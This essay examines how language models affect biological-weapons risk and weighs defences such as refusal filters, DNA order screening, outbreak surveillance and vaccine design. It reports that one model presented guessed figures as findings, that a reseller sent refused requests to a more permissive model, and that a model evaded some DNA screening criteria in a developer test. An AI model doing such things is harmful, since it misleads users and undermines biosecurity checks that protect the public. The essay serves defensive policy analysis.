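Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, treats the model as having reached the lower threshold but not the higher one. Experts found the model good at reviewing research but poor at original ideas and strategic judgement. Some figures it gave turned out to be guesses, and users without expertise tended to miss such errors. Anthropic calls the remaining catastrophic risk from known weapons "low, but still not negligible" with its safeguards in place. In June, Anthropic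 was less reassuring about the earlier Mythos 5, which it thought could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors" without safeguards.

Claude Mythos 5.2, from November, also stayed below the higher threshold. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Anthropic's finding of "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment" in the model's scientific work. Mowshowitz agrees with the decision but complains that Anthropic hasn't made clear what result would have changed it. In an outside review of the Mythos 5.1 assessment, MCNAIR points out that the conclusion rests mostly on tests with people, which may have involved fewer than ten experts. A few experts can find serious weaknesses in a model, but they can't show that no capable team would work around those weaknesses.

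OpenAI's "High" category covers models that could meaningfully help a novice create severe biological harm. OpenAI put GPT-5 in that category in 2025 as a precaution, while saying it did not have "definitive evidence" that the model could do this. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) applies the same category to all three models in that family, including the cheapest. These classifications mean OpenAI can no longer confidently rule out that its models could seriously help an attacker, but they don't show that anyone has used such help.

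### Physical obstacles

The most common reply is that information was never the main difficulty. In the early 1990s, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, equipment and trained scientists, but its attempts at biological attacks caused no known casualties. An attacker has to obtain materials, work for weeks without being noticed and avoid infection, and a model can't do these things for them.

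*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that inexperience offers little security because the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, which many people already have and others can learn. Automation could also make manual skill less important. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test in which Sequitur Research measured how much of a simulated laboratory project OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra could carry out by itself.

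Physical obstacles still stop some people, whatever advice a model gives, but they are least effective against governments. A policy analysis described in ScholarPeer's *No Single Safeguard Stops AI-Aided Bioweapons, Analysts Argue* (2026) proposes nine layers of defence and concludes that cutting off information and materials may block a lone attacker, but that other countries mostly have to deter a state programme.

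### Screening requests

Developers can stop some attackers before they obtain anything from a model. The models decline dangerous requests, and separate filters check conversations. For example, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it sent flagged requests to a weaker model.

How reliably models refuse dangerous biology requests varies between companies. In SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the model refused 66 percent of high-risk biology prompts and answered 99 percent of safe ones, while the best systems refused more than 90 percent of the high-risk prompts. Stricter filters also block more legitimate research. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85 percent in August to reduce false positives, while still barring fields such as virology and toxicology.

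The same experiment can help develop a vaccine or a weapon. Anthropic describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could have supported weapons development. In one, filters limited a researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, which provided mostly clerical help. In another, a reseller sent requests to a competitor's more permissive model when Claude would refuse them. Anthropic banned the reseller's accounts, but the operator was back within days.

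In two further cases, the filter hardly interfered because it was designed to stop novices from making known weapons, and these researchers were studying new compounds that might become medicines. Anthropic concludes that a filter "cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm" when it can't tell what a user intends. Anthropic doesn't claim that any of the scientists meant harm, so the cases are evidence of the limits of filters, not of a weapons programme. Even the scientists may not know the purpose of their work. Most of the thousands of researchers in the Soviet Union's secret programme believed they were doing basic or defensive research.

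Anthropic checks users as well as requests. Biomedical organisations can apply for access to Mythos 5.2, the same model as the public Fable 5.2 but with fewer restrictions, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). This should let a hospital do research that the public filter blocks. However, a state laboratory can look as respectable as a hospital. Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, also objects that no law requires developers to block such research at all.

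None of this stops someone who downloads an open-weight model and removes its refusals. If open-weight models trail closed ones in biology by about as much as they do in hacking, a closed model's safeguards keep a new ability from most attackers for four to seven months. A developer can leave dangerous biology out of an open-weight model's training data, but every developer of a capable model would have to do the same for this to work.

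### Checking DNA orders

Many laboratories order DNA from specialist suppliers instead of making it themselves. A supplier can compare each order with known dangerous sequences and ask who the customer is and what the DNA is for. These checks apply regardless of which language model, if any, an attacker used to plan the work.

Language models could help with the most time-consuming parts of screening orders, such as confirming that a customer's laboratory exists and comparing the order with the laboratory's published research. False alarms are also easier to handle here than in email filtering, because a supplier can telephone the customer and delay the order by a day, whereas a wrongly deleted email may never be read.

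The weakness of DNA screening is that an attacker can look for a supplier that doesn't do it, even if suppliers with 95 percent of the market do. Gounder lists gaps in screening among the problems that the Anthropic cases expose. Attackers could also use models to try to get an order past the checks. In Anthropic's test of this, Mythos 5.1 evaded certain screening criteria but did not reliably produce usable designs, and the company doubts that the test predicts real-world success. Better screening software would help suppliers that use it, but only laws or agreements can get the others to screen.

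### Watching for outbreaks and designing vaccines

If an attack succeeds, early detection can save many lives. A model could read clinical notes, laboratory reports and local news in many languages, and alert health officials to an unusual cluster of illness. If infections double every four days, detecting an outbreak 12 days earlier would mean finding it at about 100 infections instead of 800. But those 100 people would already be infected, and officials would still need tests, hospital beds and a way to stop the spread.

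Models can also help scientists design countermeasures. Anthropic had five teams spend 16 hours planning how to protect a crop from a hypothetical engineered disease. Each team paired a biologist with a specialist in language models, and two of the biologists specialized in plant disease. Graders couldn't reliably tell those two teams' plans from the other three, and seven of nine participants said the task would have been impossible without the model. These results are encouraging, but the teams didn't test their plans on plants.

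Design usually takes up little of the time needed to develop a vaccine. In January 2020, Moderna settled on the design of its COVID-19 vaccine two days after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. American regulators authorised the vaccine in December. A model that produced the design instantly would have saved two days out of about eleven months, most of which went on trials and manufacturing. Models might shorten some of that work, for example by analysing results or preparing documents for regulators, but researchers still have to wait to see whether vaccinated people fall ill.

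The following table compares these defences with masks and ventilation, which protect people without any help from a model:

| Defence | Can it act before anyone is infected? | Does it work if the attacker has an open-weight model? | What else does it need? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening requests | Yes | No | Reliable checks on users |
| Checking DNA orders | Yes | Yes | Screening by every supplier |
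| Watching for outbreaks | No, but it can limit the spread | Yes | Clinics, tests and quarantine |
| Designing vaccines | Only if scientists prepare for the disease in advance | Yes | Trials, factories and vaccination |
| Masks and ventilation | Yes, if already in place | Yes | Stockpiles and building work |

Checking DNA orders is the only defence in the table that uses models, can act before infection and still works against someone with an open-weight model, so it is probably the best place to use models. Masks and ventilation work against many airborne diseases without anyone having to predict which one an attacker will choose.

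### Which reading this case supports

Language models can contribute to four of the five defences against biological weapons, but these weapons are the clearest case in which models are not enough without other measures. Even a perfect warning or vaccine design protects nobody until people act on it, and better models do little to shorten the slowest steps.

It is much less certain whether models increase expected harm overall. If they doubled the chance of an attack, defenders would have to halve the average deaths per attack to keep expected deaths the same. Earlier detection might achieve that for a slow-spreading disease with good treatments, but probably not for one that spreads quickly and has none. No one has measured how much models change the chance of an attack or the number of deaths it would cause, and the laboratory trials measure only part of what an attacker would need.
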